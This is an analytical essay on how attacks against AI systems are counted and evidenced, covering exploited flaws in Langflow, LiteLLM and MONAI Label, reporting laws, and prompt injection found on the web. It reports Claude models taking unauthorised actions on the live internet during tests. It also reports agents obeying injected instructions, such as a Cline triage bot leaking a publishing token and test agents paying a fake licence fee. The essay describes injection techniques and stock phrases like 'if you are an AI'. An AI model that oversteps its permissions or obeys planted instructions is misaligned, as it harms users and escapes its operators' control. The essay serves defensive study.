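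Even this search missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while collecting logs for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, which contained the incident. Anthropic disclosed it in September and widened the search to about 481 million logs. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and no other case of similar severity was found. The wider search is reassuring, though it relied on a model from the same family as those under investigation.

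Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and dismissed evidence that their targets were real. A database editor who classified the cause in August would have had good reason to record the July explanation, which the company later revised.

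These events can also be counted in different ways. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers in a single entry, with an AI-generated summary, what Anthropic counted as three incidents and six runs. The entry is dated 1 September, a month after the disclosure and several months after the earliest break-in, in April. A chart of entries by date would therefore show the incidents later than they happened.

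In another case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. For these tests, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In each of these cases, the organisation that ran or commissioned the tests chose to disclose what happened. We don't know how many other developers have searched their logs, or what they would find.

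### What reporting laws add

A legal duty to report makes disclosure more likely. If the victims in the invented example had to disclose every attack they noticed, the records would show 200 thefts and 80 chatbot cases instead of 20 and 40. They would then correctly show that thefts are more common, but only two and a half times as common, when the true figure is ten times. The duty would not directly reveal attacks that nobody noticed.

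The most relevant new duty comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products through a platform launched by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running three days later. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue (Mondaq, *CRA Reporting Obligations*).

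This should produce evidence that voluntary databases rarely get, because a manufacturer must report even if the news is embarrassing. But the duty leaves several gaps for anyone who studies attacks on AI:

- It begins only when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product. A company that monitors little will have little to report.
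- Flaws found through good-faith research do not by themselves trigger it, as Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains.
- Standalone cloud services generally fall outside its scope, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's guide. They are covered if they contribute to a product's main function.

The exception for cloud services matters because many people use AI models through a provider's servers. An exploited flaw in AI software that a company sells for installation should fall under the Act, but stealing a hosted model by querying it might well fall outside the Act, depending on how the provider sells the service.

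The notifications also go to the authorities, not the public. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that they reach ENISA and the national response teams of the countries where the product is available, and that the authorities may delay sharing in exceptional circumstances. Manufacturers must tell affected users but may withhold technical details that would help attackers. Secrecy is sensible while a flaw is unfixed, but outside researchers will benefit only if the authorities later publish counts or case descriptions, preferably with the number of products in use.

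Laws written specifically for AI have narrower reporting triggers. Sidhu and colleagues compare several. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so near misses do not count. California's SB 53 covers the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that hurts nobody is not reportable under that clause, even though it might be the most useful case for a defender to study. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. The four break-ins by Claude models would probably not have been reportable in California either, since nobody was hurt and the clause on deceptive models excludes certain evaluations.

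### Less analysis of each software flaw

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts used to aim to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE entry. Since 15 April 2026, they have done this only for entries that meet certain priority criteria. The others stay in the database with the label "lowest priority", and NIST has no immediate plan to analyse them.

NIST (2026) reports that submissions to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts worked through nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. NIST also moved the unanalysed backlog from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely provides its own severity score when the submitting organisation has given one. Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw.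 The agency had been struggling with the backlog for more than two years (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*, 2026). In August it asked for public comments on how to modernise the database (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

The cut makes it harder to count flaws in AI software. CVE covers all kinds of software, so researchers have to pick out the AI products, and NIST's product lists were a convenient way to do that. An entry for a little-known AI library may now lack such a list unless somebody else supplies one. A drop in the number of AI flaws found this way could therefore result from NIST's workload. Flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue are a partial exception, because NIST has always analysed those first and had none of them in its backlog.

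## Which flaws in AI software are exploited

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers publish, so a long list of CVE entries for AI products is poor evidence of a threat. To judge which flaws matter, people usually look for a KEV entry, a high EPSS score or public exploit code. The best-known figures for AI software are hard to interpret without distinguishing between these three kinds of evidence.

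### How a flaw comes to count as exploited

In *KEVology*, Beardsley, a former head of the KEV section at CISA, writes that most additions rest on evidence shared by security vendors, incident responders and other government bodies. He adds that a flaw must also be relevant to US federal civilian interests. The requirement for a workable remedy keeps out some exploited flaws too. A Windows flaw known as BlackLotus was still missing in early 2026 because mitigating it takes effort and expertise. An attacker could therefore exploit a flaw in a little-known AI library for years without it ever being added to KEV.

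Commercial lists are longer because their conditions for listing a flaw are looser. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, includes flaws that have no remedy or no federal relevance. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of the year. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 for the same six months, and 82 for CISA's list.

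An EPSS score forecasts exploitation, while KEV lists flaws that have already been exploited, so a flaw in KEV can have a low EPSS score without either being wrong. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, compares the two on its page *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*. On 17 September 2026, about half of KEV's 1,713 entries had an EPSS score of 0.5 or more, but 24% scored below 0.1.

Exploit code is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody has written a program meant to use the flaw, and the program may not work. Exploit Intel's *CISA KEV Gaps*, an online tracker, lists 346,361 CVEs. Of these, 53,621 (15%) have public exploit code, 4,857 (1.4%) are known to have been exploited, and 1,583 (0.5%) are in KEV. About eleven flaws have exploit code for every one known to have been exploited. VulnCheck found exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs from 2025 and linked much of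 the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of it nonfunctional or misleading.

### How many AI flaws CISA has listed

By 23 November 2026, KEV contained at least twelve flaws in AI software. Of these twelve, six are in Langflow, three are in LiteLLM, one each is in Ray and MLflow, which developers use to run and track machine learning work, and one is in MONAI Label, a tool for medical images. Expel, a company that monitors its customers' networks for attacks, listed ten of them up to 19 August. Its list also includes an eleventh flaw, not counted here, in the security scanner Trivy. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the third LiteLLM flaw was added in early September, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the MONAI Label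 flaw was added on 23 November.

Twelve is a minimum, and the number depends on which software is classed as AI, because KEV entries have no field for this. The September batch also included Starlette, a general web framework that many AI servers use, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. Including both would bring the total to fourteen.

Of the 495 newly exploited flaws VulnCheck counted, 28 were in AI products, and it saw attackers use ten of the 28 on its own decoys. CISA added only four of the twelve flaws above in the same six months. VulnCheck's count is higher partly because it treats more kinds of software as AI products, including workflow tools such as n8n, and partly because CISA has stricter conditions for adding a flaw.

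None of these counts shows how likely an AI flaw is to be exploited, because that also requires the number of AI flaws. Across all software, the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number newly published, according to VulnCheck. The share in Exploit Intel's tracker is also 1.4%, but VulnCheck's ratio measures something different, because many of the flaws exploited in those months were published years earlier. VulnCheck's ratio was 2.7% in late 2023. It fell because the number of newly published flaws grew faster than the number newly exploited, so the fall doesn't mean there were fewer attacks.

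### Expel's estimate of 4.2%

Expel is one of the few organisations that have tried to measure how often flaws in AI software are exploited. In August 2026 it reported that it was tracking more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 AI products and that 4.2% of them showed exploitation. This rate isn't comparable with the 1.4% for all software, for several reasons, so it doesn't show that AI flaws are three times as likely to be exploited.

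Expel counts a flaw as exploited based on news reports and KEV entries, but also on EPSS scores and proofs of concept. For one flaw in Gradio, a tool for building web pages around models, it cites only a proof of concept and an EPSS score of 85%. If a proof of concept is enough, the fair comparison is with the 15% of all CVEs that have exploit code, and AI flaws then look safer than average.

They probably aren't, because the count is incomplete even by that definition. Expel describes ten tools in detail and finds exploit evidence for 33 CVEs in them. Nine of the tools have exactly three such CVEs each, and Langflow has six. Each number matches the number of rows in that tool's table, which Expel introduces as the "top three" or "top six". Somebody probably chose how many rows to show and then added them up. RadicalNotion.AI's *langflow-ai Vulnerabilities* lists 36 Langflow flaws with public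 exploit code, which is more than Expel's total for all ten tools.

The percentage doesn't fit its stated denominator either, since 33 out of 1,250 is 2.6%. The ten tools have 770 CVEs in Expel's summary table, and 33 out of 770 is 4.3%, so the published figure probably describes only those tools. Expel says it focused on these ten for CVEs exploited in the wild, so they are a poor guide to the other 40. Some totals also differ between the table and the text, at 82 and 55 CVEs for LangChain and 102 and 96 for OpenClaw.

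A stricter count includes only the flaws in Expel's own list of KEV entries, which reduces the 33 to nine, or eight without Trivy. Those eight are 1.0% of the 770 flaws, about twice the 0.5% for all software in Exploit Intel's tracker. But six of the eight are in Langflow. The other nine tools have 649 flaws, of which two (0.3%) are in KEV. These figures are good evidence that attackers favor Langflow, but they provide hardly any evidence about AI software in general.

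To estimate the exploitation rate soundly, researchers would start from a list of AI products fixed before anyone looked at exploitation, and check every CVE in those products against the same standard, such as an attack observed by a named source. They would also give each flaw the same time to be exploited, perhaps a year from publication. Otherwise the many AI flaws published in recent months would lower the rate because attackers have had little time to use them. They would then compare the rate with that of ordinary server software of similar age and exposure. Even then, the rate would partly depend on where people look for attacks. Several security companies run Langflow decoys, so attacks on Langflow are more likely to be noticed than attacks on an obscure library.

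### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool in which users build AI applications, called "flows", by connecting blocks on a screen. A flow might take a question, search a database and send the results to a language model. Langflow is attractive to attackers because it is designed to run code that users supply, and a typical server holds keys to AI services, cloud accounts and databases.

*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, which Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity wrote for VulnCheck, lists twelve exploited Langflow flaws. Only one of them was known to be exploited before 2026. CISA has listed six of the twelve.

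| Flaw | How it works | Listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A function that checks code can be reached without a login, and runs parts of the code while checking it | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow trusts requests from any website, so a malicious page can act for a logged-in visitor | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | The code-checking function runs submitted code unsafely | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
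| CVE-2026-33017 | A public function for building flows runs any code placed in the flow | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | A logged-in user can run another user's flow by supplying its ID | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Outsiders can run code on servers with default settings | 4 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 |

CISA added flaws in AI software to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog between a day and more than five months after VulnCheck listed them as exploited, so defenders who waited for KEV would sometimes have faced a long delay.

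The evidence behind a KEV entry can also be thin. The security company Sysdig saw a single operator use CVE-2026-55255 in June, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). The operator put most of the effort into CVE-2026-33017 and treated CVE-2026-55255 as "a two-request afterthought". CISA may have had further evidence, but a KEV entry doesn't show how much a flaw has been exploited. The operator also inserted a prompt to make hijacked flows leak their keys, a rare case of combining an ordinary software flaw with an attack through text.

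Decoys give a better idea of the volume of attacks. Reiter and colleagues recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on VulnCheck's Langflow decoys through three flaws, two of which CISA had not listed. VulnCheck put one decoy online on 12 May 2026, and an attacker had control of it by 20 May. That attacker harvested credentials, and another used a decoy to mine cryptocurrency.

TrendAI also ran Langflow decoys and captured 1,180 requests to the code-checking function between May 2025 and July 2026. The requests came from 70 addresses, but three of them sent about half, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. TrendAI also found that attacks on three different CVEs, including two in the table, look identical in network traffic. An analyst can tell them apart only by knowing which version the server was running and whether the caller was logged in. It is therefore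 more certain that people exploit Langflow than how many of its flaws they exploit.

In the formula from the first section, N, the number of attempts a year, is clearly well above one for a vulnerable Langflow server that anyone on the internet can reach. Reiter and colleagues could see hundreds of such servers. Langflow's 145,000 GitHub stars, from which Sysdig infers a "massive attack surface", measure its popularity among developers, many of whom may never have put a server online. The decoys can't be used to estimate N for servers behind a company firewall.

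### Twenty hours

The flaw in the public flow builder, CVE-2026-33017, is the best-documented case of fast exploitation in AI software. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the advisory to 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026 and the first exploitation attempt to 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later. GitHub had no public exploit code at that point. The advisory evidently gave attackers enough detail to write their own, since it named the vulnerable function and explained how the injected code would run.

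Sysdig observed all of this on decoys it had set up within hours of the advisory. It recorded six source addresses in 48 hours. Four sent the same code and probably belonged to one operator, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. One of them then collected the passwords and keys stored on a decoy. This is strong evidence that attackers were ready to exploit the flaw within a day, but it doesn't show that they compromised a real company in that time, and it doesn't rule out earlier attacks elsewhere.

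Whether such speed is typical depends on which flaws are counted. Half of all KEV entries were at least 251 days old when CISA listed them, according to CIRCL. VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days between publication and the first evidence of exploitation for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found a median of two to five days, but they looked only at flaws that CISA had listed within 90 days of publication, which excludes the slow cases.

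Sysdig cites a much more dramatic trend from a project called Zero Day Clock, in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. If the project groups flaws by the year of disclosure, part of this fall is an artefact. A flaw disclosed in 2024 and first exploited in 2027 is not in the data yet, so the recent years contain mostly fast cases. Lbath and colleagues applied the same 90-day limit to every year and found no trend between 2022 and mid-2026. VulnCheck also found that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. Attacks within a day are common enough to plan for, but the evidence that they are becoming more common is weak.

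AI software doesn't stand out for how quickly it is exploited. VulnCheck names security tools, developer tools, device management platforms and desktop applications as the categories that attackers exploited fastest. And CVE-2026-33017 was unusually easy to exploit, since it took a single request and no login.

### LiteLLM, Ollama and MONAI Label

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an application use models from more than 100 providers through one interface, so a single server may hold keys for many of them. Two of its listed flaws caused it to treat outside text as part of a database query or as a system command. The same release fixed both. CISA listed one in May 2026 and the other in June.

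LiteLLM was also attacked in a different way. On 19 March 2026, attackers took over the release process of the security scanner Trivy and published malicious versions of it. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that this probably led to the malicious LiteLLM packages on PyPI. LiteLLM's makers stopped releasing new packages and hired outside investigators. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors, which indicates how many organisations could have been affected but not how many were.

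Counts of exploited flaws leave out some misuse of AI software. Ollama, which people use to run models on their own computers, requires no login by default, according to Expel. Anyone who can reach an Ollama server with that setting can use its models without exploiting a flaw, and this would normally produce neither a CVE number nor a KEV entry. Ollama also has conventional flaws. VulnCheck includes it among the AI products with newly exploited flaws in early 2026, though none of the entries in Expel's KEV list concerns it. Whether strangers can connect to such a server may matter more than how many CVEs it has.

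Attackers exploited the flaw in MONAI Label before anyone had disclosed it. The Hacker News describes a campaign in September 2026 in which a suspected China-linked operator gave AI agents a list of addresses, mostly at universities in East Asia, and told them to gain access. The agents found the flaw, which let an outsider write files anywhere on the server, and exploited it in about 11 minutes. They later gained full control of the machine. Unlike most of the evidence on Langflow, this evidence comes from an attack on a real target.

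### What the exploited flaws support

Nine of the twelve flaws are easy to classify from public descriptions. Four in Langflow and the one in MONAI Label let an outsider run code or write files on a server. The two in LiteLLM caused the software to treat input as a command. The other two are in Langflow, which did not check who owned a flow and accepted requests from any website. All nine are old, familiar kinds of software flaw. None involved misleading a model, but the conditions for a KEV entry would exclude most such attacks anyway.

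The cases give good support to the advice to keep AI servers off the open internet and require a login, since attackers can't use a vulnerable function they can't reach. TrendAI's decoys had a setting called auto-login, which gave a valid session to anyone who requested one. Expel writes that turning this setting off and requiring credentials closes three of the Langflow flaws, including CVE-2026-33017. But Sysdig describes the function behind that flaw as public by design, so a server with a public flow might remain open to attack even with auto-login off. Sysdig's advice to block the function or put a login in front of the whole server seems safer. A login doesn't stop a malicious user who already has an account, or a web page that uses a victim's session.

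Good evidence also supports patching, although patching has limits. Sysdig puts the median time for an organisation to deploy a patch at about 20 days. At that pace, a Langflow server would have stayed open to attack for about 19 days after the first attempts to exploit CVE-2026-33017. CISA gave federal agencies until 8 April, 22 days after the advisory, but allowed only two or three days for the Langflow flaws it listed in July and August. No patch existed when the agents attacked MONAI Label.

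Fixing one flaw may also leave a similar one behind. A researcher discovered CVE-2026-33017 while examining how Langflow's developers had fixed CVE-2025-3248. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports two more critical flaws in November. Operators who expect more such flaws have a reason to restrict access as well as patch.

The malicious LiteLLM packages support almost the opposite advice, because updating quickly could have installed them. Expel recommends pinning each package to an exact version and hash. The hash matters because the Trivy attackers moved existing version labels to point to malware. A user who had pinned only the label would have received the malicious code, but pinning the hash of a clean copy would have prevented this.

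There is one encouraging case for isolation. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an AI agent, run by a Chinese-speaking attacker, that tried to exploit CVE-2026-33017 and failed because the target had a restrictive configuration. Public records rarely show a control stopping a real attempt. But the article doesn't name the setting responsible, and the agent responded by looking for other flaws, including some in n8n. The crude formula leaves out this kind of switching. Isolation is also weaker in shared services. Separate sandboxes for each customer can contain injected code, but CVE-2026-55255 let an attacker run a victim's flow through Langflow itself, with the victim's credentials. Lbath and colleagues found no measured outcome for either least privilege or isolating systems that can't be patched.

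Attackers repeatedly targeted stored keys, so keeping fewer of them on an AI server should reduce the harm from a successful attack, though nobody has measured by how much.

These cases don't test most of the AI-specific advice. Limits on queries, training on doctored inputs and checks on training data protect the model or its outputs, but these attackers targeted the server. Someone who can run code on a server may be able to copy a model stored there without querying it.

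Even the well-supported controls lack a comparison of outcomes with and without them. VulnCheck and TrendAI could provide one with fairly little extra work, since they already run decoys. They could put identical copies of Langflow online, place a randomly chosen half behind a login, and publish how many copies attackers took over in each group.

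## What has been observed of attacks on models themselves

Unlike the attacks on Langflow and LiteLLM, attacks on a model's inputs or training data seldom appear in CVE or KEV. The evidence about them comes mainly from searches of the web, tests by security companies and a few well-described cases.

Prompt injection has the most evidence, but that evidence is easy to overrate because people often conflate four findings: that malicious text exists, that a model read it, that the model followed it, and that harm resulted. A search of web pages can establish only the first. Establishing the others requires logs from the system that read the page, a test, or a victim who comes forward.

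### Malicious text on the web

In April 2026 Google reported a search for indirect prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each. The archive lacks most social media because it skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling. Google first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection, so Google had its Gemini model judge the intent of the text and whether it looked out of place on the page. People then checked the results.

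Most of the remaining prompts were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One prompt lured AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of prompts meant to steal data and some meant to delete the user's files, but it attributed most of these to site owners running experiments or pranks. It saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

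Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute counts, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also did not say whether it was counting pages, sites or distinct prompts.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the best absolute counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases. After reviewing 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. These are minimum figures, because the search would miss unusual wording, most other languages and pages that show the prompt only to AI agents. One template appeared on 540 pages of a single host,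 so if Google counted pages, one site owner could cause a 32% rise in a small category.

Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table shows the main aims of all 15,387 injections. Some have more than one aim.

| Aim of the prompt | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce rubbish | 8,469 | 1,840 |
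| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Make the model run a harmful command | 157 | 24 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

About four-fifths of the injections in Common Crawl came from the sites' own operators. Much of this reflects a dispute between site owners and the companies whose software collects their content. The 13 attempts to obtain secrets, which are closer to what most security advice is about, make up less than 0.1% of the total.

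In the same week that Google published its findings, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten prompts on live sites. One gives an AI agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Others look less serious than his labels suggest. A prompt that he classifies as theft of API keys (the credentials that programs use to access a service) also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden text that players look for in hacking competitions, so the page may be part of a puzzle. Another, which he calls a denial-of-service attack, asks for a poem about corn. Sewani concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but he documents only the prompts, not an agent that obeyed one.

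Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani does suspect "organized tooling", because the same wording appears on several sites. Khodayari and colleagues confirm that reuse is common, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found. But people also copy amusing or useful snippets from each other, so shared wording is weak evidence of organisation.

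### Whether models read and obey the text

About half of the 15,387 injections are in HTTP headers, technical information a server sends along with a page. A program that gives a model only the page's text would discard the headers, so many of these injections may never reach a model.

To measure how often models follow injected instructions, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct prompts from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the models received plain text, and small models reached 8% in that format. With raw server responses the rate was only 0.2%, but a quarter of those runs failed, mainly because the input was too long for the model, so the low rate is not good evidence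 of resistance. In six runs the model recognised the injection but still followed it.

Together, the two results suggest that a model summarising random pages from the archive would obey an injection roughly once in 8 million pages, and that the instruction would usually be a nuisance rather than a danger. The true rate for an agent could be much higher. The experiment gave each distinct prompt equal weight, however common it was, and tested no agents with tools. More importantly, attackers try to bring agents to their pages.

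*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a site that does this. The site advertises a fake Python library and is full of keywords that raise its search ranking. Hidden text tells AI agents that they need a $3 licence to fix an error, and provides a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. Zscaler linked the site to an account with ten code repositories, each leading to a similar site. This looks more organised than most of what Google found.

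Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four of them paid. This is good evidence that a malicious site can trick an agent with generous permissions into paying, but it doesn't show that anyone lost money. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount that the site requested. Some agents may have paid by card, which the wallet would not show. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent paid, because the site also asks human visitors for money.

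Yet the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records financial losses and classifies the harm as realised. Zscaler may have encouraged this reading by describing its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". Anyone counting incidents from the monitor would include this case as a successful fraud.

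Severity ratings can cause similar confusion. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 22 techniques for constructing malicious prompts on the web. Its paper *Fooling AI Agents* rates an attack's severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders can rarely see which prompts succeed. A command to delete files is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent with access to files ever reads the page.

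### Prompts in the software supply chain

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that people install as an extension to the VS Code editor. In July 2025 someone inserted malicious code into its public repository, and Amazon distributed the code to users in version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the insertion to an access token with overly broad permissions in the system that builds the extension. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the inserted commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources.

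The attacker delivered the prompt through the supply chain and needed the assistant's access to the user's computer to do damage. But the code contained a syntax error and didn't run, according to the copy of the AWS bulletin on OffSeq, a site that tracks security threats. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems. The malicious prompt therefore reached users, but there is no evidence that an assistant acted on it.

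The case supports giving build systems narrower permissions, but it is not evidence that any control works, because the attacker's own mistake prevented the harm. Defences that teach a model to distrust outside text might not have helped, because this prompt arrived inside Amazon's own software.

In February 2026 an attacker combined the two methods in the opposite order to attack Cline, another coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort problem reports on GitHub. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a report with a prompt injection in its title. According to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the bot carried out the injected instruction, which gave the attacker a token for publishing new versions of Cline. On 17 February the attacker used the token to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, a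 separate AI agent. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), confirms the stolen token and the added installation script.

Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in eight hours, though the number of affected computers may be lower because one computer can download a package several times. An unwanted agent with full access to a developer's computer is a serious security failure, even if the agent, OpenClaw, is not malware. A model read a malicious prompt and obeyed it, and the result was an incident in the strict sense. An operator could have stopped the attack without solving prompt injection, by keeping the publishing token out of reach of a bot that reads messages from strangers.

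### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes subscriptions, starting at around $150 a month, to tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations or web pages with hidden prompts. The calendar tool is the most worrying because an invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it. An AI assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read the prompt even if the victim hasn't opened anything.

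These advertisements are evidence that some criminals expect to find buyers, but they don't show how many people buy the tools or whether the tools work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process one of the PDF prompts as intended. It also writes that most reports of prompt injection still come from research and speculation, and suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. Underhill's (2026) August article, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, retells this research and isn't a second observation.

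Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67%. This total includes people discussing agents as tools for their own attacks, so the rise for prompt injection alone could be larger or smaller. Mentions are also a poor proxy for attacks. Talk of ransomware fell by 49% on the same forums, probably in part because some of it moved to closed channels.

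The security company ESET examined 900,000 "skills", small components that give an AI agent new abilities, in public repositories. The number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). Some of these malicious skills override the user's instructions, while others download ordinary malware. The figures cover the skills ESET found available and don't measure how many people installed them.

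### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The identity frauds remain the clearest cases in which evasion led to financial loss. More recently, attackers have tried to evade language models with text. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained a hidden instruction for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an instruction has worked against a real review system.

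In another case, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the group put a prompt about nuclear weapons into a malicious script. The group presumably hoped that the topic would make a model refuse to analyze the script. This shows that real attackers now take AI analysis into account, but whether the trick works still has to be tested. A defender could do that with fairly little effort by running the script through common analysis tools with and without the prompt.

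There is much less field evidence for poisoning of training data. The best cases are still the old ones in Garraghan's review, namely Microsoft's chatbot and the odd ransomware samples. Newer reports use "poisoning" more loosely. When Zscaler warns of "RAG poisoning", it means that a false page could enter the documents a system searches before it answers. The page can mislead the model but doesn't change its training, so removing the page should solve the problem, whereas the effect of bad training data is much harder to remove.

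Poisoning could also be common without anyone noticing. Developers often train language models on text from Common Crawl, so some of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found have probably ended up in training data. The researchers did not test whether training on these injections affects a model.

The evidence for extraction has improved since Garraghan's review, which included no extraction incidents. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. If the accusation is right, extraction happens on a very large scale. But the evidence is in Anthropic's private records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the copied answers improved the other companies'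 models.

Many criminals don't need to copy a model because they can use someone else's account. Bitsight found a seller offering a hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for its use. Protecting API keys is ordinary security work, and it may prevent more of this kind of theft than any defence against extraction.

### Academic threat models and real attackers

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of an old complaint about the gap between research and practice. A gradient shows how a model's output would change with each small change to its input, so an attacker who can compute it can search efficiently for a change that fools the model. Computing a gradient normally requires access to the model's internals. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers use simpler methods. For example,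 phishing pages that got past a commercial image-based detector had blurred, cropped or partly covered company logos. Apruzzese's team wanted researchers to consider what an attack costs and to model the whole system, since a real product usually has other defences around the model.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al., 2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and traced many of them to a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. The sample is small and includes only incidents that someone was willing to report, but it fits the argument that attackers use simple methods, as does most of the evidence from 2026. About 99% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were simple instructions to drop the task and do something else. Unit 42 likewise contrasts severe attacks in research with mostly low-impact cases in practice, although it believes its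 own discoveries have begun to close the gap.

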